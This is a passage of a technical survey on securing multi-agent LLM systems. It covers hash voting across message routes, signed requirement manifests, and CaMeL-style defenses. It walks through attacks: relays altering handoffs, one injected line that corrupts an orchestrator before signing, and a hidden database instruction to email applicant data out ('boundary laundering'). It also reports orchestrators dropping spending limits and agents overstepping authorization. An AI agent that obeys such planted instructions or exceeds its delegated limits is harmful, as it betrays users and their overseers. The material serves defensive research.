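Estimates of the overhead vary widely. Three studies tested NVIDIA's H100: *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, 2025), *Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré), and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026). *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used the newer B200.

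| Measurement | GPU | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek | H100 | 4% to 8% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 22% for a small model, 0.3% for one with 32 billion parameters |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% for two models |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1% to 3% when well configured, 30% to 40% with standard software |

Wang and colleagues give 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed, whereas the table divides it by the normal speed. Their figures are the right ones for deciding how much extra hardware to buy, and they suggest reserving 15% to 25%.

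Asad and Grunseid offer a plausible explanation for much of the variation. The GPU computes as fast as before, but each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because the link is encrypted. These delays add up in software that sends hundreds of small commands for every word, but bundling the commands reduces them to a single delay. Both work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this market, so an independent test of the 1% to 3% figure would be useful. Even so, for large models on well-configured software, the slowdown no longer looks like the main obstacle, and the attacks on attestation are more serious.

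### One order over five routes

MIRROR needs no special hardware. A route is one way of delivering a message, such as a particular broker or gateway. For example, the purchasing agent might send "pay invoice 17, 400 euros" over five routes.

1. The purchasing agent adds a sequence number and a timestamp to the order, puts it in canonical form and computes its SHA-256 hash, which is 32 bytes long.
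2. It sends the full order and the hash over three routes. Over the other two, the witness routes, it sends only the hash.
3. The payment agent waits for a limited time and counts the hashes. A route that delivers nothing has no vote, but the agent still needs a majority of all five.
4. If at least three routes report the same hash, the payment agent looks for a full copy that produces this hash and acts on it. Otherwise, it rejects the message.

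Lun and colleagues prove that this works if fewer than half the routes are bad and both agents are honest. The proof for five routes starts with a genuine order m, its hash H(m), and at most two bad routes.

At least three routes are then honest, and all of them report H(m). The bad routes can give any other hash at most two votes, so only H(m) can win. At most two of the three full copies travel over bad routes, so at least one genuine copy arrives. A bad route may deliver a false order m′, but the payment agent hashes every copy itself and accepts only one that produces H(m). The payment agent therefore accepts only m, since the attacker would have to find a different order with the same SHA-256 hash, which nobody knows how to do.

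With three bad routes, the protection fails completely. All three report H(m′), which gives the false order a majority. Only two routes are witnesses, so at least one of the bad routes was assigned a full copy, and it delivers m′ instead.

For a message of 10 kilobytes, or 10,000 bytes, the scheme sends

3 × (10,000 + 32) + 2 × 32 = 30,160 bytes

in total, about three times the size of the message. Sending the full message over all five routes would take 50,160 bytes. A single copy with a 64-byte signature would take 10,064.

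### What the hash does and does not do

The hash in MIRROR has no key, so it cannot authenticate the order by itself. A broker that changes the order can attach a new hash that matches. The payment agent detects the change only because the data from the other routes differs.

The hash is still useful because it lets the witness routes vote without carrying the whole message, and it ties the copy the payment agent uses to the result of the vote.

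The vote also does not show who wrote the order. If an outsider can publish under the purchasing agent's name at three of the brokers, those brokers will deliver the same false order and form a majority. Each broker therefore has to authenticate its senders. Unlike a signature, the vote cannot later serve an auditor as proof of authorship.

### Why the number of routes can mislead

If all five routes run through one provider, an attacker who takes over that provider controls all five votes, and adding more routes through the same provider would not make the system safer. Lun and colleagues therefore count groups of routes that can fail together, and require each group to hold fewer than half the votes.

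| Routes at each provider | Most votes lost with one provider | Most votes lost with two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | – | No protection |
| 3, 2 | 3 | 5 | Fails if the larger provider is compromised |
| 2, 2, 1 | 2 | 4 | Survives any one provider |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | Survives any two providers |

The 2-2-1 split fails if an attacker compromises any two of its providers, because any two together hold at least three votes. Three routes at three providers would also survive the loss of any one provider, and would need only two full copies. The two extra routes in the 2-2-1 split help mainly when individual routes fail separately.

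It is hard to know which routes are independent. Liu and colleagues found routers that buy their access from other routers, so two providers with different names may depend on the same third company. Routes can also share software. If five brokers run by different companies all install the same poisoned package, as users of LiteLLM could have done in March, one attacker controls all five votes. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden connections can defeat the scheme without warning.

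### What the tests of MIRROR show

Lun and colleagues tested MIRROR with five routes against their own version of the agent-in-the-middle attack. The attacker sent the same false message over every bad route, which is its best strategy against a vote. On programming tasks in AutoGen, the attack succeeded in none of the tasks with one or two bad routes and in all of them with three or more. In further tests below that threshold, it also failed in every combination of two frameworks, four team structures and three sets of tasks, and in a separate system built on MetaGPT.

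The researchers say this sharp change follows directly from the proof. The result confirms that they programmed the vote correctly, but it does not test whether real routes are independent, because all five routes were parallel requests inside one program and shared one backend. Under the researchers' own rule, these routes form a single group with all five votes.

They also compared MIRROR with an LLM judge, a second model that reads each message and blocks suspicious ones. The next table gives averages over the four team structures.

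| Tasks and framework | Attack success with the judge | Harmless outputs the judge blocked | Attack success with MIRROR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, AutoGen | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Exam questions, CAMEL | 0% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Programming, AutoGen | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Programming, CAMEL | 0% | 40.9% and 44.2% | 0% |

In the MetaGPT system, the judge stopped only some of the attacks and used 35 times as many tokens as the unprotected system. MIRROR used no extra tokens, because the sender writes its message once and then copies it. However, the comparison covers only messages altered in transit. A judge might detect a harmful order from a compromised purchasing agent, whereas MIRROR would deliver it unchanged.

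Lun and colleagues did not measure how much time the vote adds or how often honest routes would disagree because one reformatted a message. They also did not compare MIRROR with signatures, which they recommend to anyone who already has a system for managing keys.

### Delivery when some routes fail

With a single broker, the sender can at best notice that an order is missing. MIRROR delivers the order even if two of the five routes withhold it, because the other three still form a majority. The limit of two is the same as for forgery, but here ordinary outages count toward it as well as attacks. If two routes are hostile and a third is down for repairs, the remaining two cannot form a majority, so the payment agent rejects the genuine order. It still does not accept a false one.

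Suppose that each honest route is down 1% of the time, independently of the others.

| Hostile routes | Honest routes that must work | Chance that the order fails to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 3 of 4 | 0.06% |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3% |

With two hostile routes, MIRROR is less reliable than a single honest broker, which would fail 1% of the time. A company that expects both attacks and outages needs more than five routes.

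The software in the tests also replaced any route that disagreed with the majority. An attacker could exploit this by slowing down an honest broker until its vote arrives too late, because the system may then replace that broker with one the attacker controls. Lun and colleagues suggest dropping a route only if it reports the same false hash as another route, but they have not tested this rule.

Sending an order over several routes works better when the messages are signed, because the payment agent can then recognize the genuine order without a vote. One honest route out of five is then enough. With two signed copies, each sent through a different provider, the order would still arrive if either provider failed. The two copies would total about 20,100 bytes, a third less than MIRROR with five routes.

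### More brokers, less secrecy

MIRROR makes messages harder to change, but it also makes them easier for an attacker to read because three brokers receive the full order instead of one. If each has a 1% chance of a break-in during a year, independently of the rest, the chance that an attacker can read the orders rises from 1% to about 3%. The chance that an attacker can forge orders, which requires control of three of the five routes, falls to about 0.001%.

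The two witness brokers may learn the content as well. A broker that knows what the company's orders look like can compute the hash for every amount from 1 to 10,000 euros and see which one matches. A long random value in each order would prevent this guessing. The agents could also encrypt the order before sending it, but that would require keys, which they could use to sign the order instead of relying on the vote.

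### Choosing between AEGIS and MIRROR

| Question | AEGIS | MIRROR with five routes |
|---|---|---|
| Who can read the message? | The enclave and the model provider | Both agents and at least three brokers |
| When can an intermediary change it? | If the enclave or its attestation fails | If one attacker controls three routes |
| Can an intermediary block it? | Yes, the host can | Only if attacks and outages affect three routes |
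| Whom must the user trust? | The hardware's maker, whoever guards or runs the machine, and the auditors of the code | A majority of the routes, and both agents |

The two also suit different paths. AEGIS fits the path from an agent to a model, where messages are often confidential and the provider will not change its service. MIRROR would work there only if the provider generated a single answer and returned it over every route. Otherwise, an agent that sent the same question through five routers would probably get five different answers, and no hash would have a majority.

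MIRROR fits short orders between agents that use several brokers, provided the orders are not secret. A broker could also run in an enclave, but it would have to store messages that are waiting for delivery. AEGIS is designed to avoid storage because a host that controls the disk can restore an old copy of the data. Restoring a broker's old data could bring back an order it had already delivered, and the payment agent might receive it twice.

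An orchestrator that splits tasks and writes its own instructions is a harder case for both designs. MIRROR would deliver its instructions unchanged, including any mistakes. An enclave with a confidential GPU could prove which program and model the orchestrator runs, and keep the orchestrator's operator from reading the tasks. But an LLM can leave out a spending limit when it rewrites a task, even if the program around it runs exactly as published.

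## When the orchestrator is itself an endpoint: experiments on signed handoffs

Suppose the purchasing agent asks the orchestrator to "settle this month's supplier bills, but ask me before paying more than 1,000 euros". The orchestrator looks up the bills and orders the payment agent to "pay invoice 23, 4,000 euros", leaving out the limit. The order has a valid signature, nobody changed it on the way, and an enclave could prove which program produced it. The payment agent still pays the 4,000 euros without the purchasing agent being asked.

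The company could hide the request from a broker, but not from the orchestrator. Because the orchestrator writes the order itself, its signature shows only where the order came from, not whether it matches what the user wanted. A mismatch can occur even without an attacker.

### Requirements that get lost on the way

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured how many policy facts disappear when an orchestrator splits a task among subagents. They used 100 variants of the anti-money-laundering checks that banks run on customers. The system lost 56% to 85% of the facts between components with a 32-billion-parameter model, and 3% to 6% with GPT-4.1-mini. A single agent that did the whole task with the 32-billion-parameter model lost none, so the handoffs caused the loss.

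Both models are old, and the gap between their results makes it hard to guess a current model's figure. Even 3% would matter to a company that makes thousands of payments, because a lost spending limit produces no error message. Chen and colleagues also cite a study in which handoff summaries kept the facts but dropped the restrictions on how agents could use them.

### A test of signed requirement lists

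In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues tested whether signing the user's requirements would help. They preregistered the main study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before running any model. They added some parts after seeing the first results, but fixed the plan for each before running it.

Every run followed the same steps.

1. The orchestrator, the only agent that reads the user's request, writes a handoff with the requirements.
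2. A relay delivers the handoff to two workers and a merger.
3. Each worker proposes values for its own settings.
4. The merger combines the proposals into a final decision.
5. In some versions, a check then examines the decision. If it finds a violation, the merger gets one chance to repair it. If the repair fails too, the system does nothing.

The requests were synthetic, and each had three settings and two mandatory requirements. In one request, granting administrator rights required a security review, and a security review ruled out vendor network access. The team preferred to have both administrator rights and vendor access, but the rules did not allow that combination. Each request also contained a withdrawn draft rule and six irrelevant sentences.

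The researchers compared three main forms of handoff: a free-text summary, a structured JSON list and a signed manifest. The first two had no check at the end. For each requirement in the manifest, the orchestrator copied the sentence word for word and added a formula that a program can evaluate, such as "if the review is 1, vendor access must be 0". Ordinary code removed any item whose quotation did not appear in the request, then signed the list with a key that no model saw. The same code checked the signature on arrival, and a deterministic verifier, a program with no model in it, tested the final decision against every formula. The researchers also tested an unsigned manifest to separate the effect of the signature from that of the verifier.

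The next table gives the share of runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in which the system carried out a decision that broke at least one requirement. Each cell covers 48 tasks.

| Threat | Free text | Structured list | Unsigned manifest | Signed manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay shortens the handoff | 75.0% | 56.2% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| Relay alters one requirement | 91.7% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 0% |
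| False tool result tells a worker that the requirement has changed | 75.0% | 64.6% | 14.6% | 14.6% |
| False tool result tells the merger that the requirement is only advisory | 60.4% | 52.1% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Across the attacks in the last three rows, signed manifests cut unsafe decisions from 69.4% with structured lists to 9.0%. The signature accounts for only part of this drop. It made a difference in just one row, where the relay altered the manifest and, without a signature, the verifier enforced the forged formula. In the other rows the reduction came from the verifier, and most of that benefit also appeared without an attacker, because the model broke a requirement in more than half of the ordinary runs with a structured list.

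The system also became safer because it more often refused to act. Without an attacker, it decided correctly in 43.8% of runs with either a structured list or a signed manifest, but with the manifest it declined to decide in another 39.6%. When the relay altered a signed manifest, the system refused in 97.9% of runs.

The "signatures" in these runs were message authentication codes made with one shared key. The researchers later repeated all 832 recorded checks with a separate signing key for the orchestrator in each run and got the same verdicts.

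### Code as a checker, and the errors it cannot see

Chen and colleagues gave the verifier and an LLM checker the same manifests and decisions. Of 61 first decisions that broke a requirement after a false tool result, the verifier caught 78.7% and the LLM checker 59.0%. On a small set of 28 correct decisions, the LLM checker's false-alarm rate was 42.9 percentage points higher than the verifier's.

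The verifier missed about a fifth of the bad decisions because it can enforce only what is on the orchestrator's list. The orchestrator had captured 85.1% of the requirements correctly, and many of the items it listed as mandatory were only preferences. The researchers then replaced its list with an oracle manifest, built from the known correct requirements, and unsafe decisions fell to zero under every threat. The design guarantees this result when the list is complete and the verifier enforces it exactly, but the test shows that all the unsafe decisions the verifier had missed came from how the orchestrator interpreted the request. The oracle manifest also raised correct decisions without an attacker from 43.8% to 60.4%.

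### One line before the signature

An attacker can exploit this weakness by altering the orchestrator's input before the orchestrator signs anything. Chen and colleagues added one line to the text the orchestrator reads. The line withdrew a requirement, rewrote it, or told the orchestrator to omit it. The rule that every item must quote the request did not stop a rewritten requirement, because the attacker's line was now part of the request.

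They ran this attack on Qwen3-8B and on two other small models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b. Each figure is again the share of runs with an unsafe decision.

| Situation | Handoff | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | Structured | 56.2% | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| No attacker | Signed | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Relay alters a requirement | Structured | 91.7% | 83.3% | 100% |
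| Relay alters a requirement | Signed | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| One line added before signing | Structured | 79.2% | 72.2% | 97.2% |
| One line added before signing | Signed | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |

Under this attack, every unsafe decision with a signed manifest came from a manifest that was already wrong when the code signed it, so the signature protected the attacker's version until it reached the merger.

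The results for the two other models also weaken the case for signed manifests when nobody is attacking. Both rarely broke a requirement with a plain structured list, and they did slightly worse with a manifest because the verifier enforced wrongly extracted items. With gpt-oss-20b, the share of correct decisions fell from 97.2% to 63.9%, mostly because the orchestrator failed to produce a usable manifest in 8 of 36 tasks. For a model that already follows instructions well, the main reason to sign is to prevent tampering.

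Payment systems have a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues cite work on AP2, a protocol in which shopping agents sign their purchases. In that work, text in a product description led an agent to fill a cart the user had not intended, and the signature on the purchase was still valid.

### Checking the list before signing it

Chen and colleagues then wrote eight rules for the step before signing and tested a program that implements six of them. Among other things, the program checks that each mandatory item comes from a sentence with a word such as "must", that every such sentence in the request appears in the list, and that exceptions stay attached to the requirements they modify. If a check fails, the program does not sign.

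The researchers applied it to the recorded runs, where it blocked all 76 unsafe decisions that the added line had caused. The check for missing requirements would have caught all of them. It also refused 45.8% of harmless requests with Qwen3-8B, 11.1% with gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% with gemma-4-12b.

Only five of these 34 refusals across the three models prevented a correct decision. In 16 others, the system would otherwise have made an unsafe decision even without an attacker, and in the remaining 13 it had failed or refused anyway. A company would still have to deal with the refused requests, probably by asking a person.

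The perfect result against the attack is much less well supported. The researchers took the program's word lists partly from the attack lines it had to catch, and the attacker did not adapt. They point out that an attacker could keep the original sentence as the quotation and change only the number in the formula. "Ask me before paying more than 1,000 euros" could then appear with a formula that allows 10,000, and the program would sign it. Under one of the untested rules, the system asks the user to confirm the list before it does anything irreversible. The user would probably notice the false number if they read the formula as well as the quotation.

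The study tested only small models, apart from 12 tasks on a low-cost OpenAI model, and only requirements that fit into simple formulas. It also assumed that the orchestrator was honest, if fallible, and that the surrounding code was trustworthy. A company that rents its orchestrator from an outside firm cannot assume either, because the firm may also run the signing code.

### An injection that crosses between protected agents

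If a single line can corrupt an orchestrator, an obvious response is to protect each agent against prompt injection. CaMeL, one of the stricter defenses of this kind, divides an agent between two models. One, the planner, receives only the user's instruction and writes a program that fixes in advance which tools the agent may call. The other processes untrusted data, such as emails, but cannot call tools. An instruction hidden in an email therefore never reaches the planner.

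Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this protection can fail when several such agents work together. They connected an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL protection. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

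1. The database agent fetched the records. Its planner never saw them and kept to its plan.
2. The orchestrator's planner did not see them either. But its program inserted the summary into a sentence for the notification agent: "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", followed by the text.
3. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's instruction. Its planner read the hidden instruction and added the email to its program.

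The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction when it passes from one agent to the next. They also prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents two separate channels, one for the instruction and one for data that the receiving planner cannot see. The software that runs the orchestrator's program tracks the provenance, or origin, of every value and stops any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The provenance record travels with the data to the next agent.

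They tested this on MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo in which an orchestrator divides the work among specialized agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded against separately protected agents were cases of boundary laundering. The 12.9% average comes mostly from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and attacks never succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without protection. The researchers caution that stronger attacks might succeed.

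On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL protection lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing the data. For example, if a database returned records for the wrong dates, the program might still use them.

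In the invoice example, a supplier could hide "also pay invoice 99" in the text of invoice 17. Under multi-CaMeL, the payment agent's planner would receive only an instruction to pay the attached invoice. A false account number in that invoice would still arrive as data, and the money would go to that account unless a separate policy blocked the payment. CaMeL supports such policies, but the experiments ran without them. The current software can also lose track of where a value came from in some programs with branches. Multi-CaMeL protects an honest orchestrator from the data it handles, but an operator who controls the orchestrator's software could turn the tracking off.

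### A bad orchestrator compared with a bad subordinate

Several experiments suggest that a compromised orchestrator does more damage than a compromised subordinate, though the size of the difference depends on the setting.

In *PEAR*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of agents in which a planner divides the task and an executor carries out the steps. They placed a malicious instruction in either agent's permanent instructions. With GPT-5 models, attempts to cause a harmful action succeeded in 84.41% of cases through the planner and 70.90% through the executor. With Gemini models, the two rates were the same, at about 85%, but attempts to leak private data succeeded more often through the planner (76.76%) than through the executor (63.24%). Even without an attack, a weak model did more harm as planner than as executor.

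The contrast is much sharper in *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where five agents debate a question and an orchestrator gives the final answer. When three of the five agents conspired to promote a wrong answer, 28.30% of the previously correct answers became wrong. When the attacker controlled the orchestrator, all of them became wrong, and the system also read or changed something without permission in every task. The 100% result is unsurprising, because the attacker told the orchestrator to ignore the debate, but it shows how little honest agents can do when one party decides the final answer. Using GPT-6 Astra instead of GPT-4o reduced the conspirators' success rate to 3.28%, but better debaters would not help against an orchestrator that discards their answers.

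An honest orchestrator can limit the effect of a bad subordinate. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made some agents introduce mistakes. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy with one agent above two others that talked to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in two other structures.

However, an orchestrator may believe what its subordinates report. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), Claude Opus 5 delegated reading to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku alone accepted forged versions of 22 out of 180 facts. The combined system accepted 20, although Opus accepted only about one when it read the same material directly. OpenAI's Codex showed a similar pattern: the weaker model alone accepted 58 forgeries, and the system accepted 44. A company that uses its strongest model as orchestrator therefore still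 has to check what the weaker models report.

### Limiting what the orchestrator can decide

A company could do without an orchestrator, but then every agent that passes on part of a task writes instructions for the next. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system and found that a single malicious agent could cause up to 100% of tasks to fail. In one attack, the agent rewrote the user's task so that every later agent solved the wrong problem.

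Their defense starts with the user's signature on the original task. Each later agent checks that signature, along with the task's identifier, its deadline and the list of agents allowed to work on it. In the invoice example, the payment agent would receive the purchasing agent's signed request together with the orchestrator's order. The orchestrator could no longer drop the 1,000-euro limit unnoticed or invent a payment for a task nobody had assigned, but it could still decide which bills belong to this month. The payment agent would also see the whole request, including any parts it didn't need.

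*MasDrift* (Xu et al., 2026) provides some evidence that this works. On 600 harmless tasks, comparing each high-impact action with the user's original request kept agents within their authorization, while relying on the chain of delegation did not. The comparison only slightly reduced the work they completed. The tasks involved no attacker, so the result concerns agents that overstep by mistake.

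Laws and colleagues also have agents sign their messages and link them in a chain of hashes. An auditor can later reconstruct who did what, and the auditor attributed 98% of attacks to the right agent. This deters misuse and helps with repairs, but it doesn't reverse a payment. They assumed that malicious agents do not work together.

The purchasing agent can also limit the authority it hands over. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes signed mandates that can only become narrower as agents pass them on. An orchestrator with a mandate to pay approved suppliers up to 1,000 euros per bill can give the payment agent a mandate to pay one supplier 400 euros, but not 4,000. It also cannot change "ask a person first" into "pay automatically". The payment software verifies every signature and every narrowing step in the chain. A dishonest orchestrator could still order five payments of 900 euros,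 so the software also needs a limit on the total.

On the way back, the payment agent can sign its receipt and encrypt it for the purchasing agent, as it would with an untrusted broker. The orchestrator then can't report an unpaid invoice as paid, change the amount on the receipt or read the bank details, though it can still withhold the receipt. This works only for results that the orchestrator doesn't need itself. If it has to keep the month's payments within a budget, it must see the amounts, and the payment agent can encrypt only the rest.

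The orchestrator in *MADBench* was powerful because it assigned the work, wrote the final answer and controlled the tools that made changes. A company can divide these duties. For example, the orchestrator proposes payments, only the payment agent can access the bank, and an approval agent that gets invoices directly from the accounting system must also sign each order. The orchestrator then can't pay anyone on its own or support a false order with a false invoice. But if both agents use the same model, the same hidden instruction may work on both.

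The last measure is to put ordinary code between the order and the bank. *CONTINUITY* (2026) treats an action proposed by an LLM planner only as data until a deterministic verifier approves it, and gives the planner's explanation no authority. For invoice 17, the code would look up the amount, the supplier's account and the payment status in the accounting system. The orchestrator could not then raise 400 euros to 4,000, send the money to a new account or have the invoice paid twice, however convincing its message.

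The rules in that code should not come from the orchestrator. If the orchestrator extracts the spending limit from the request, one added line may remove the limit, as happened with the signed manifests. The purchasing agent can instead send the limit in a fixed field under its own signature, or the company can set it in the payment system. Some conditions, such as "pay only if the work was satisfactory", are too vague for code to check, so a person or another model has to judge them.

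Even with all of these measures, the orchestrator still chooses which valid bills to pay first, and it can leave one out. Checks on individual payments can't detect a payment that was never ordered. The purchasing agent can find the omission only by comparing the receipts with its own list of bills, which repeats part of the orchestrator's work.
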